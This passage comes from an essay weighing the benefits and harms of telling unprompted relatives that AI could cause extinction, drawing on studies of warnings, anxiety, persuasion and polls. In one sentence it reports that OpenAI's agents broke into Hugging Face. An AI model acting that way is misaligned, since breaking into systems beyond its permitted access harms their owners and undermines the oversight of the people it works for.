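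The participants were mostly Western adults, and the researchers usually measured only immediate reactions. Bridgland later led a study of warnings in daily life, described in Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025). For a week, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary of the warnings they saw online and whether they went on to look at the material. Nearly 90% looked, mostly out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress were no more likely than others to avoid the material.

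The figure of 90% probably includes many people who looked at some things and skipped others. PsyPost's *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* reports that around 11% of people always avoided the material and more than a third always looked. Some people do seem to use warnings to choose what to look at, even if the warnings don't keep most people away.

The wording of a warning also matters. In an experiment described in Setionago's *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (2026), 143 adults watched a 12-minute film with scenes of violence and a fatal car accident. One group first read a detailed warning about the content and the feelings it might cause, another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw just an age restriction. The three groups were about equally anxious afterward, but over the next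 three days, those who had read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had read the detailed one. The researchers suspect that a vague warning puts people on the lookout for a threat they can't identify.

However, too much detail can make people more anxious. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) studied the screens social media companies use to blur upsetting pictures. A detailed description of the hidden picture made people more anxious than a screen with no description, but a brief one did not. The two experiments are compatible because one counted memories over several days and the other measured how people felt while looking at the screen. The safest wording may be short but specific. The paper also notes that descriptions reduce how often people view negative images, so they may help people refuse where a bare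 warning would not.

*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026) summarises the film experiment and a second study, and recommends saying what the material contains and how people may feel about it. The sister can't fully describe the contents without giving the news away, but she can name the subject and say that it is bleak. She can more easily describe how it may feel, by telling her aunt that she slept badly for a while after reading about it. This gives her aunt some idea of what hearing it may be like, though it may also make her aunt more curious.

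That curiosity is a reason not to read too much into a yes. When the aunt says "go on, then", she may only want to find out what the fuss is about, as many of the young people with diaries did. Saying no to a person can be more effective than scrolling past a warning on a screen. Someone who scrolls past a blurred picture can go back and uncover it a minute later, but the aunt will hear nothing more about AI risk from her niece if the niece keeps her word.

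The sister also shouldn't expect her question to make the subject easier to hear about. Doctors who follow SPIKES warn patients that bad news is coming, and a film differs from a diagnosis, but these experiments give little reason to think that a warning alone helps. It may help more to give people a way to cope. In *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025), researchers tested warnings that told people to distract themselves or to think about a picture differently. Participants found the pictures less distressing with these instructions than without them. In the first of the two studies, researchers trained participants in both techniques beforehand. It would be odd for the niece to train her aunt this way, but she can at least let her aunt change the subject.

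People like to have the choice, which is still a good reason to ask. *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) surveyed 205 German students, leaving out seven who already knew the meta-analysis. Of the rest, 83% wanted warnings before potentially upsetting material, even though 60% expected a warning to make them feel worse before they saw it. The students were not a representative sample, and some were mistaken about what warnings do, but many seem to have wanted them despite knowing the main drawback. Bridgland still gives warnings in her own classes, but she tells her students that these won't change how they feel about the material and encourages them to take steps to manage their reactions.

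### The closest and most distant cases

The comparison with the photograph fits best when a speaker deliberately frightens people who can't get away. Suppose a campaigner visits a class of nine-year-olds and, without telling their parents, describes in detail how machines might kill their families, hoping the children will make their parents sign a petition. The children have no warning and can't leave, and the campaigner needs them to be upset. By contrast, the activists in Sydney who showed passers-by chicks going into a grinder would have sent the children to find a parent.

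Among adults, the comparison fits fairly well when someone shrugs off the danger and the speaker replies, as PauseAI suggests, that everyone they care about will die. The speaker adds no evidence and is only trying to make the listener feel worse. The comparison fits less well when a passenger tells an Uber driver once that AI might kill everyone and then lets the driver talk about something else. That is still a heavy thing to tell someone who has to keep driving, but the driver may want to know, and the passenger has left out anything gruesome.

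The comparison is weakest when people have chosen to listen or when listening is their job. A relative who opens a long letter about AI can stop reading at any point. A senator can't reasonably complain that a constituent brought up something frightening, because hearing about public dangers is part of a senator's work. If an aunt asks her niece whether she really believes the warnings about AI, the niece can say yes, because her aunt asked.

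## How much harm the news does to people who did not ask

Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone could be shaken for an evening or lie awake for months. Whether to bring it up depends a good deal on which is more likely, and people on both sides have mostly guessed. Barten expected little distress, based on social media reactions to earlier articles. But according to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that prophecies of doom make many people feel helpless, so they get depressed and give up instead of looking for solutions.

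### What researchers have measured

In the most useful study, researchers would tell half of a random group about AI extinction risk, then ask everyone over the next few months how they were sleeping and whether they felt hopeless. Studies like that are hard to find. Researchers have more often measured whether the news changes what people believe.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk that Soares gave about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, the average estimate rose by 12 percentage points. The survey had no question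 about whether people were upset, so its results don't distinguish those who were distressed from those who were not. All the respondents had also chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, so the survey doesn't measure how the news affects people who did not ask for it.

An earlier experiment with 1,200 Americans did measure feelings. Some read a frightening article about AI risk, some a hopeful one, some a mixture, and a control group read none of them. The frightening article raised the share who called the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and fear seemed to be the main reason. But participants described their emotions straight after reading, largely so that the researcher could check that each article had the intended tone. The results therefore show that an article can frighten people at first, but not how long the fear lasts.

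*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* measured anxiety as one of its main outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 170 Americans to read a short article about either social networks where AI agents talk only to one another or ordinary, helpful uses of AI. Those who read about the AI-only networks were significantly more likely to see AI as an existential threat, mainly because of the heavy AI users in the group, and general anxiety about AI followed a similar pattern. A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't mean that anyone was badly frightened. The article also described a strange new technology and did not say that everyone might die. In a similar experiment with 314 people, stories about AI gaining control over humans made participants more anxious about losing their jobs to it.

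In one study, however, reading about possible problems with AI did not increase people's general concern about it. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes the October 2025 study, in which 403 Americans read about 16 problems, one at a time, and rated their general concern at the beginning and end. The passage on superintelligence warned that if such a system went wrong, it could mean "the end of all life on earth." Superintelligence came thirteenth among participants' worries, well behind scams and misinformation.

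That is mildly reassuring about adults who read a paragraph on a screen. Many of them were already fairly concerned, though, so their answers may have had less room to rise. Concern is also different from distress, since people can be concerned about pensions without thinking about them for months. In a YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, but only 14% were very concerned, and neither figure measures distress.

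Larger surveys measure anxiety about AI more carefully, but most of that anxiety is about things other than extinction. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports the answers of 3,270 adults in January 2025. Their average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, somewhat below the midpoint of 84. The scale covers learning to use AI, losing work to it, society's dependence on it and the creepiness of humanlike machines, so a person could be terrified of extinction and still get a low score. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, did include fear of a machine revolt among the nine kinds of anxiety they measured in 1,151 adults. But they questioned everyone only once, so their survey can't show how a warning affects someone who hears it.

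Jo's (2026) psychiatric review, *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, lists "existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future" as one of five kinds of AI anxiety, none of which is a recognised diagnosis. Jo thinks that warnings from prominent experts may strengthen this kind, and a warning from a trusted relative plausibly could too. But Jo finds only limited evidence that anxiety about AI causes psychiatric symptoms, and prefers to call it a stress that can make existing problems worse. As an example, the review cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which stress from using AI accounted for about 12% of the variation in their anxiety. That study measured stress about coping with the technology, not fear of catastrophe, and its result may partly reflect anxious people finding technology more stressful.

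News of this kind probably makes some people more anxious in the short term. Nobody seems to know how many of them are still anxious a month later.

### What worried people report

*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses fears about AI at work. Thompson says she has "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that it also affects clients who don't work in technology. Therapists are well placed to notice when people suffer, but they don't meet the people who heard the same news and weren't troubled by it. Fears about AI also include the fear of losing one's job, which may be more pressing in Silicon Valley.

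The fullest first-hand accounts come from people who work on AI risk or have read about it for years. On a forum for effective altruists, a parent who thinks humanity could be wiped out within a decade or two described weeping after reading a detailed scenario of the next few years. The worst thought was that a young son might never grow up. The parent mostly avoids dwelling on the future, for fear that doing so would cause lasting damage. One friend of the parent was depressed for a couple of months when AI advanced faster than expected. Another compared life to crossing a very high glass bridge, where he usually looks ahead and feels normal but now and then looks down.

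Somebody the parent knew had understood the danger for some time, but of all their conversations about it, only one with a person whose family was like their own made it feel real. This matters particularly for the sister. The aunt may have scrolled past the same claim many times without worrying, and still be shaken when a niece with small children says she believes it.

Some people who believe the news are not very distressed by it. Another parent replied that they lecture on global catastrophes and think every day about the chance that their two-year-old will not reach adulthood. They said this doesn't bother them very much. The boy had faced worse odds in intensive care as a newborn. The parent thought knowing about the danger had made them more grateful for time with him.

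A coach who works with people in AI safety described a different problem, loneliness. Clients said that when they tried to explain their anxiety to friends, they either ended up giving a twenty-minute lecture on AI or were told at once that somebody must have it under control. Even a therapist might need most of a session to catch up. The coach admitted a professional interest in the problem and had not seen any study of how AI safety work affects the people who do it.

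These accounts come from a self-selected group. People who feel little about AI risk rarely write a post saying so, and those who suffer most may have stopped reading the forum. The writers also hear about AI risk every day, often through their jobs, whereas the aunt may hear about it once. But they have colleagues who understand the worry and work that might reduce it. If the aunt takes the news badly, her niece may be the only person she knows who can talk about it without laughing or making her feel worse. The accounts show that belief in AI risk can cause months of misery, but not how often it does so in people who never went looking for it.

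### What climate anxiety can show

Because there is so little direct evidence, one might look to research on climate change, another danger that most people learn about from the news and cannot stop alone. The best-known study, *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 from each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, for example by affecting how they slept, ate or studied.

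These numbers are strong evidence that worry about a distant, shared danger can trouble people, but they don't measure the effect of being told about it. Worry was generally greatest in countries already hit hard by extreme weather, such as the Philippines, where many respondents had presumably lived through typhoons. Respondents also reported their feelings about climate change, which doesn't establish that they had an anxiety disorder, and some who said that it affected their sleep may have slept badly only once.

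Ogunbode and colleagues (2022), in *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*, surveyed more than 12,000 people in 32 countries. Those who came across more information about the effects of climate change, and paid more attention to it, tended to be more anxious about climate change. More anxious people had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the 32 countries. This fits the view that frightening news harms people, but anxious people may also read more frightening news. Both are probably true to some extent.

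AI differs from climate change in ways that could make the news easier or harder to bear. Because the danger from AI is disputed, the aunt can reasonably tell herself that it will probably come to nothing, which someone whose village has flooded twice can't do about climate change. But climate change gives people small things to do, such as flying less, which may comfort them even when the effect is tiny. It also seldom threatens to kill everyone at once, while the worst AI forecasts predict human extinction within a few years. Climate research is a good reason to take the possibility of lasting distress seriously, but the 45% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of what would happen to people who hear about AI.

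The coach also suggested pre-traumatic stress, which is distress about a terrible event that has not happened yet. Researchers first studied it in soldiers about to go to war, and others later applied the idea to climate scientists. It may well suit a person who tests dangerous AI models for a living, but an aunt who uses a chatbot for recipes is hardly in the position of a soldier about to go to war.

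### Fear without a remedy

Helplessness recurs in this material, and critics made the same complaint about Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Forlini thought the post was "more likely to create anxiety than change", because Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should resign. He mainly asked other AI researchers to think about what they were building, which left nearly everyone else who saw the post with nothing to do. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for *Puck News*, added that Coxon had revealed no company secrets that anyone could investigate. Taylor Lorenz predicted that fear on this scale would lead to "terrible policy."

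Forlini did not think Coxon had done more harm than good. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, which made his sincerity easier to believe, and a post without many details might make it easier for other researchers to speak up. People on social media also soon supplied the missing advice to call one's legislators.

The charge that the post caused anxiety is plausible but hard to check. Polls later that month found widespread concern, though Forlini notes that anxiety about AI was already at a record high after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

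It is also unclear how much a remedy would have helped. In the study by Ogunbode and colleagues, anxious people in 24 countries were more likely to do something for the environment, yet anxiety was associated with poorer wellbeing in almost every country studied. Acting on a worry doesn't obviously cure it, although people might have felt even worse if they had done nothing. Coxon may not have known of a remedy, and making one up would have been no better. The critics' complaint is still fair on behalf of people like the aunt, who can do so little with the warning.

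The amount of harm also depends on how many people hear the warning. Suppose, for illustration, that a short warning causes one person in 10,000 to lose a month's sleep. A niece who tells ten relatives will almost certainly harm nobody that badly, and if she does, she may notice and be able to help. A post that reaches 100 million people would cause 10,000 of them to lose that much sleep, and its author would never meet any of them. The post might also do far more good than the niece can. But not knowing anyone who was badly upset is a much better defence for her than for someone with a mass audience.

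### Children and people already in distress

The evidence on adults gives little guidance about children. The youngest people in the climate survey were 16, and research on what younger children make of AI extinction risk is even harder to find. Adults still have good reasons to be more careful with children. A nine-year-old can't judge whether 10% is a sensible estimate, and may not grasp that a 10% chance of something doesn't mean it will happen soon. Children can't vote or easily leave the room, and they rely on adults to tell them whether they are safe.

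The American Academy of Pediatrics has general advice about frightening news that seems to apply to AI risk. It suggests that parents first ask what a child has already heard, then answer questions simply and leave out graphic detail. A child who has heard something about robots at school may only want to know whether the family's vacuum cleaner is dangerous, and an uncle who starts explaining superintelligence would be answering a question the child did not ask.

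Advocates are unsure about telling children, and one 14-year-old's calm reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is little evidence either way. But most 14-year-olds have phones, and some will already have seen Coxon's post or one of its many imitations. If a teenager asks whether AI is going to kill everyone, a truthful answer that leaves room for more questions is "Some experts worry about that, many don't, and a lot of people are working on it." "Don't be silly" is a poor answer from someone who thinks it might. With somebody else's child, the speaker should talk to the parents first, because they know how easily the child is frightened and will be the ones there if the child is scared at night.

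Some adults also need more care than others. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which lonelier people and those more prone to negative emotions were more pessimistic about what AI would do to the world. In the German survey, anxiety about AI was highest among women, older people, retired people, those with less education, and those who were divorced or widowed. These are averages, and many people in these groups are less anxious than people outside them. Loneliness also matters because a person who lives alone has nobody to talk to after the visitor leaves.

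Jo recommends that clinicians find out whether a patient's fear of AI is in proportion to the danger, whether it has become fixed and unrealistic, and how it affects the patient's life. Poor sleep, withdrawal from other people and thoughts of suicide are warning signs. Jo also asks clinicians to watch for patients who turn to chatbots for comfort instead of other people, which may leave them more isolated.

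A relative can't assess anyone in this way and shouldn't try, but she can use the same signs to decide when to keep quiet. If her aunt is depressed or newly bereaved, she can leave AI for another time. If a cousin already believes that machines are watching him through the television, an earnest talk about AI deceiving its makers could do real damage, even if all of it were true. And if anyone responds by talking about suicide, the speaker should drop the subject of AI, stay with them, and help them reach a doctor or a crisis line.

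A speaker can easily miss these signs, since people often hide depression from their families. This is one of the better reasons to ask first, because someone who knows she is barely coping can then say "not today" without explaining why.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Frightening news can also harm people who were not in the conversation. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman and set an outside gate on fire. Authorities allege that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old who had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, and that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down (WYSU, 2026). The attack injured nobody, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

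When police arrested the man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's CEO, they found a document on him. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, the document discussed the risk that AI poses to humanity and "our impending extinction." Prosecutors say he was also carrying the names and addresses of AI company executives.

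The blame soon spread beyond the suspect. In a headline, Fortune (2026) called him an "AI doomer", a label that also applies to thousands of people who have never threatened anyone. PauseAI condemned the attack after reports about messages on its chat server.

*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have been an accomplice, though her request may have had an innocent explanation. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that by 8 July the suspect had pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and faced both state and federal charges, with a preliminary hearing set for 19 August. His lawyer said that he had been suffering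 from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment.

If the allegations are true, the idea of extinction probably influenced whom the suspect attacked and how he justified the attack. It is much harder to say whether he would have been violent without that idea. He might have stayed at home in Texas or, if he was psychotic, fixed on another danger and another target. One case can't show which, because nobody can observe what he would have done if he had never heard of AI risk. Proof of psychosis would not settle the question either, since a delusion can draw on what a person has read.

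In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Almost none of them have attacked anyone, so the chance that a particular listener will turn violent must be extremely small, and for the sister and her aunt it is negligible.

Someone who addresses millions of strangers can less easily dismiss this concern. An audience that large is likely to include a few people in the state that the suspect's lawyer describes, and the speaker can't know who they are. This doesn't make a warning wrong, just as one arsonist wouldn't make it wrong to campaign against a polluting factory. But it gives campaigners a reason to say clearly that violence is wrong before anybody commits it, and to act when a member of their chat server starts asking where executives live.

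## Whether telling people does any good

A person can come away from a conversation about AI more worried and forget about it within days. They can also stay worried for months and do nothing, or write to their representative without feeling any different. The duty to warn requires that a warning be useful, and a change of opinion that fades in a week is of little use. Yet most researchers have measured only changes of opinion, usually within minutes.

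### How easily opinions move

Alexia Georgiadis's 2023 study for the Existential Risk Observatory found that a single article or video could raise American and Dutch adults' estimates of the chance of extinction. The standard for success was low, since a rise from 1% to 2% counted as much as one from 1% to 50%. Few people at the time named AI when asked what might end humanity, so the same articles and videos would probably teach people less today.

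Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a smaller pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives. Each person spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts, then described how it had changed their views. Overall, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about as many were more in favour of federal regulation. Of those who read an article on superintelligence, 52% were moderately or much more concerned, but that was only 13 of about 25 people.

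The pilot had no control group. Readers could easily guess what answer the researcher hoped for, and the friends may have wanted to help. Wilson also took a statistic called an effect size as proof that reading had a moderate impact, but it compares the four texts with one another, not with reading nothing. The differences between the texts could easily have arisen by chance.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found that it made little difference. They also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and were less confident that testing could make it safe. The evidence for the first change was very strong,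 with the results about 147,000 times as likely if readers' views had shifted as if they had not.

The results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed people's views about humans losing control of AI, which is the risk the sister most wants her aunt to consider. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about this before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change. They also paid each person $16.50 and left out anyone who failed a reading test, so their readers were probably more attentive than most people who come across an article about AI.

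The jump in the median estimate of the risk overstates how much views changed at the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied. People chose from seven ranges, and 61% chose the same one before and after. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. People who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates the most and gained the most confidence in their answers. They may have had the most to learn, or they may have been the least able to spot weak points in an hour's discussion. The audience at least heard Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, while few people would hear any from a relative who raised the subject.

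### What it means that extinction came last

Campaigners often cite *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people and that campaigns about jobs and children would do better. Its main evidence is a test of 18 messages with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

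Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. A message scored above zero if people chose it as the most compelling more often than as the least, and zero if the two were equal. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also scored well, and those about extinction scored lowest. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

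"Lowest" therefore means that people found the other messages more compelling. Someone who finds all four alarming must still call one the least compelling, so extinction could come last even if every message would have made people sign a petition, and jobs could come first even if none would. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, did not measure anyone's views before and after, and did not check whether anyone acted.

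The ranking also depends on how well the three sentences for each theme were written. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero. The winning theme was jobs, which people in focus groups cared deeply about but rarely saw as a reason for political action. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

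The test is still useful to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children will produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that it might produce only parental controls. The sister has a different choice to make, because she has a whole afternoon and doesn't need to pick one message out of four. (Whether it would be honest to talk about jobs when she is really worried about extinction is a separate matter.)

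### Whether reminders of death make people defensive

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for why extinction fared poorly. People underestimate how fast exponential growth can be and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The explanation that would matter most to the sister is terror management theory, according to which people have psychological defences against the fear of their own death. They identify with something that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation, and get self-esteem from living up to its values. A reminder of death should make them hold those values more tightly.

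*Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* also describes simpler defences, such as switching off a report about deaths or deciding that one isn't in a high-risk group. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, a warning that AI may kill everyone gets people's attention at first, then makes them dismiss it.

In a well-known experiment from 1994, Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories designed their own version from the published description, and the rest followed a procedure that drew on the original researchers' advice. Neither group found the effect. Across all the laboratories, the difference was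 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect is probably very small if it exists.

One of the original researchers had warned against running the study in the months around Donald Trump's election in 2016, and Klein and colleagues accept that the political climate might matter. But when Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) analysed the same data in many different ways in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report a set of other failed attempts in *Not so terrifying after all?*, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* adds two more, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

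The older literature looks stronger than it is, partly because journals prefer positive results. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results on whether reminders of death push people towards whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. Different corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis reduced it to between −0.36 and 0.15.

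A large study supports one part of the theory. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) asked 3,447 students across 22 laboratories in 11 countries to write about either their own death or dental pain. They then gave some of the students word fragments to complete, such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six. So a reminder of death leaves people thinking about it very slightly more, but this doesn't show that they become defensive.

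This removes much of the support for one explanation of the Seismic ranking, though not for the ranking itself. Trippenbach and colleagues say they had no direct evidence that the theory applies to AI. The failed replications mostly concern loyalty to a nation or culture, so they don't show that people never avoid bad news, and some people do. But people may have ranked extinction low for the simpler reason that they don't think it is very likely.

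### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides better evidence for that simpler reason. It reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the last and largest experiment, people in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

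Hoes and Gilardi tested a common complaint about people like the sister, that talking about extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, there were signs that readers thought those harms would matter less, by about 0.4 points out of ten, but this did not happen in the third.

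*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, goes too far in treating this as proof that the objection is untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments tested individuals, and it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An aunt can worry about both biased hiring software and existential risk, but a ministry with one small AI team may well have to choose between them. The sister can therefore set this objection aside more easily than a campaigner who wants the ministry's time.

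### Lasting concern and action

After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, the warning reached far more people than any experiment could. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a poll, published on 16 September, in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a *Politico* poll in which most Americans thought that AI could destroy humanity. The word "terrified" comes from the headline, and a person can answer "moderate risk" without feeling afraid.

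People also supported action to reduce AI risk. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. Asked about the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

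The warnings may not be responsible for all this. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a figure that had hardly changed since March. The question was about daily life, not survival, so the warnings may have changed people's views on survival without affecting their answers here. Still, a message that 100 million people saw did not noticeably change what Americans in general expect from AI.

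If most people already want safety standards, the sister will add little by persuading her aunt to want them too. She might do more good by getting her aunt to care enough to vote or write a letter. Jain's poll showed that many voters believe the danger is real but don't make it a priority, and any new concern has to last until the next election to affect a vote.

Evidence on how long concern lasts is scarce. Wilson, Hou and colleagues, and Hoes and Gilardi all questioned people in a single session. Polls repeated over several months usually sample different people each time, so they can't show whether someone who was frightened in September was still worried in November. The effect of *Dominion* on students' meal choices roughly halved within a week, which is a reason to expect concern about AI to fade somewhat too.

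There is even less evidence about action. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition, but their article concentrates on what people believed. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, but people often don't do what they intend, as The Humane League's experiments with a farming film suggest. Some people do act, such as Barten, whose career began with hearing a talk on the risk, but nobody knows how many others in the audience did nothing.

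### What is known about private conversation

All these studies concern texts, headlines or a public lecture, while the sister is planning a chat in a kitchen, which might work better. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election research going back to the 1940s, which found that in-person conversations with respected community members were a key influence on how people voted. An aunt can also ask her niece what she means, which she can't do with a headline.

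Raising AI risk with people who have not asked about it might also work less well. In the pilot, 79% of people said that three minutes of reading had made them more concerned. But Wilson, who had talked to friends and relatives about AI risk for months, was struck by how hard it was to persuade them that it was more than science fiction. Many replied that people always fear new technology and that the disaster never comes. Hearing that no law of nature guarantees humanity's survival seemed to help some of them, and telling them that experts were worried worked on some but not others.

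Wilson concluded that sceptics mostly don't understand the risk, but they may have understood it well enough and been free to disagree, unlike paid participants, who only had to tick a box. The post ends by thanking friends and relatives who had listened for months, including any who were "just too polite to tell me to stop." If speakers can't distinguish interest from politeness, it is hard for them to judge whether the conversation did any good.

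Researchers could learn more by asking several hundred volunteers to name two relatives each, choosing one of the two at random for the volunteer to talk to, and surveying both relatives a month later. Until someone does this, the sister has to rely on her own impressions and on stories from people who enjoy such conversations.

### A simple calculation

One way to bring the benefit and the harm together is to compare two products. Telling the aunt does more good than harm, on average, if:

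chance of useful action × value of that action > chance of lasting distress × cost of that distress

An action counts as "useful" only if the aunt would not have taken it anyway. To compare the benefit of such an action with the distress of being told, suppose that a month of lasting distress is as bad as losing a month of life. This probably overstates the harm of distress, and so favours silence. Eight billion people with an average of 500 months left to live have 4 trillion months between them. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 billion is then worth 40 months of life.

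All the figures in this table are invented, and none comes from a study.

| | Hopeful figures (invented) | Doubtful figures (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the aunt does something useful | 2% | 0.5% |
| Reduction in the chance of extinction if she does | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 trillion |
| Value of the action | 40 months | 4 months |
| **Expected benefit** | **0.8 months** | **0.02 months** |
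| Chance of lasting distress | 1% | 2% |
| Cost of the distress | 6 months | 6 months |
| **Expected cost** | **0.06 months** | **0.12 months** |

With the hopeful figures, the benefit is about 13 times the harm and the sister should raise AI risk, but with the doubtful ones, the harm is six times the benefit and she should talk about something else. Neither set of figures is absurd, and we can't use existing research to choose between them. That research measures opinions, which aren't part of the calculation, and there is no good estimate of how often the news causes lasting distress.

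The calculation does help show where people disagree. Someone who thinks letters from voters achieve nothing will reject the hopeful column even if they agree about everything else. It also shows why the sister's approach matters. Suppose asking first cuts the chance of lasting distress in the doubtful column from 2% to 0.3%, because the people most likely to be hurt say no, and the other figures stay the same. The harm then falls to 0.018 months, just below the benefit.

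### When survival outweighs everything else

The calculation so far includes only people alive today. Many people who worry about extinction also care about everyone who might live in the future, which could be a great many people. If, again for illustration, counting them makes survival worth 1,000 times as much, the benefit in the doubtful column rises from 0.02 months to 20, while the harm stays at 0.12.

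On this calculation, the chance of distress hardly matters. Even if the conversation were certain to make the aunt miserable for six months, the benefit would be 20 months. The same reasoning would justify the sister in raising the subject at a funeral, continuing after her aunt had asked her to stop, and bringing it up again the next day if that made a letter even slightly more likely, and it would also justify the devout cousin's warnings about hell.

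One response is that the calculation leaves out the chance of harming the cause. An annoyed aunt might vote against a safety law she would otherwise have supported. If she has a 0.5% chance of helping and a 0.6% chance of doing equal damage, the expected result is a loss of four months, before counting any distress. A huge value on survival multiplies both chances, so the answer depends on the tiny difference between them, which nobody can measure. This is a good reason for the sister not to trust the calculation, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with pestering an aunt when pestering would work.

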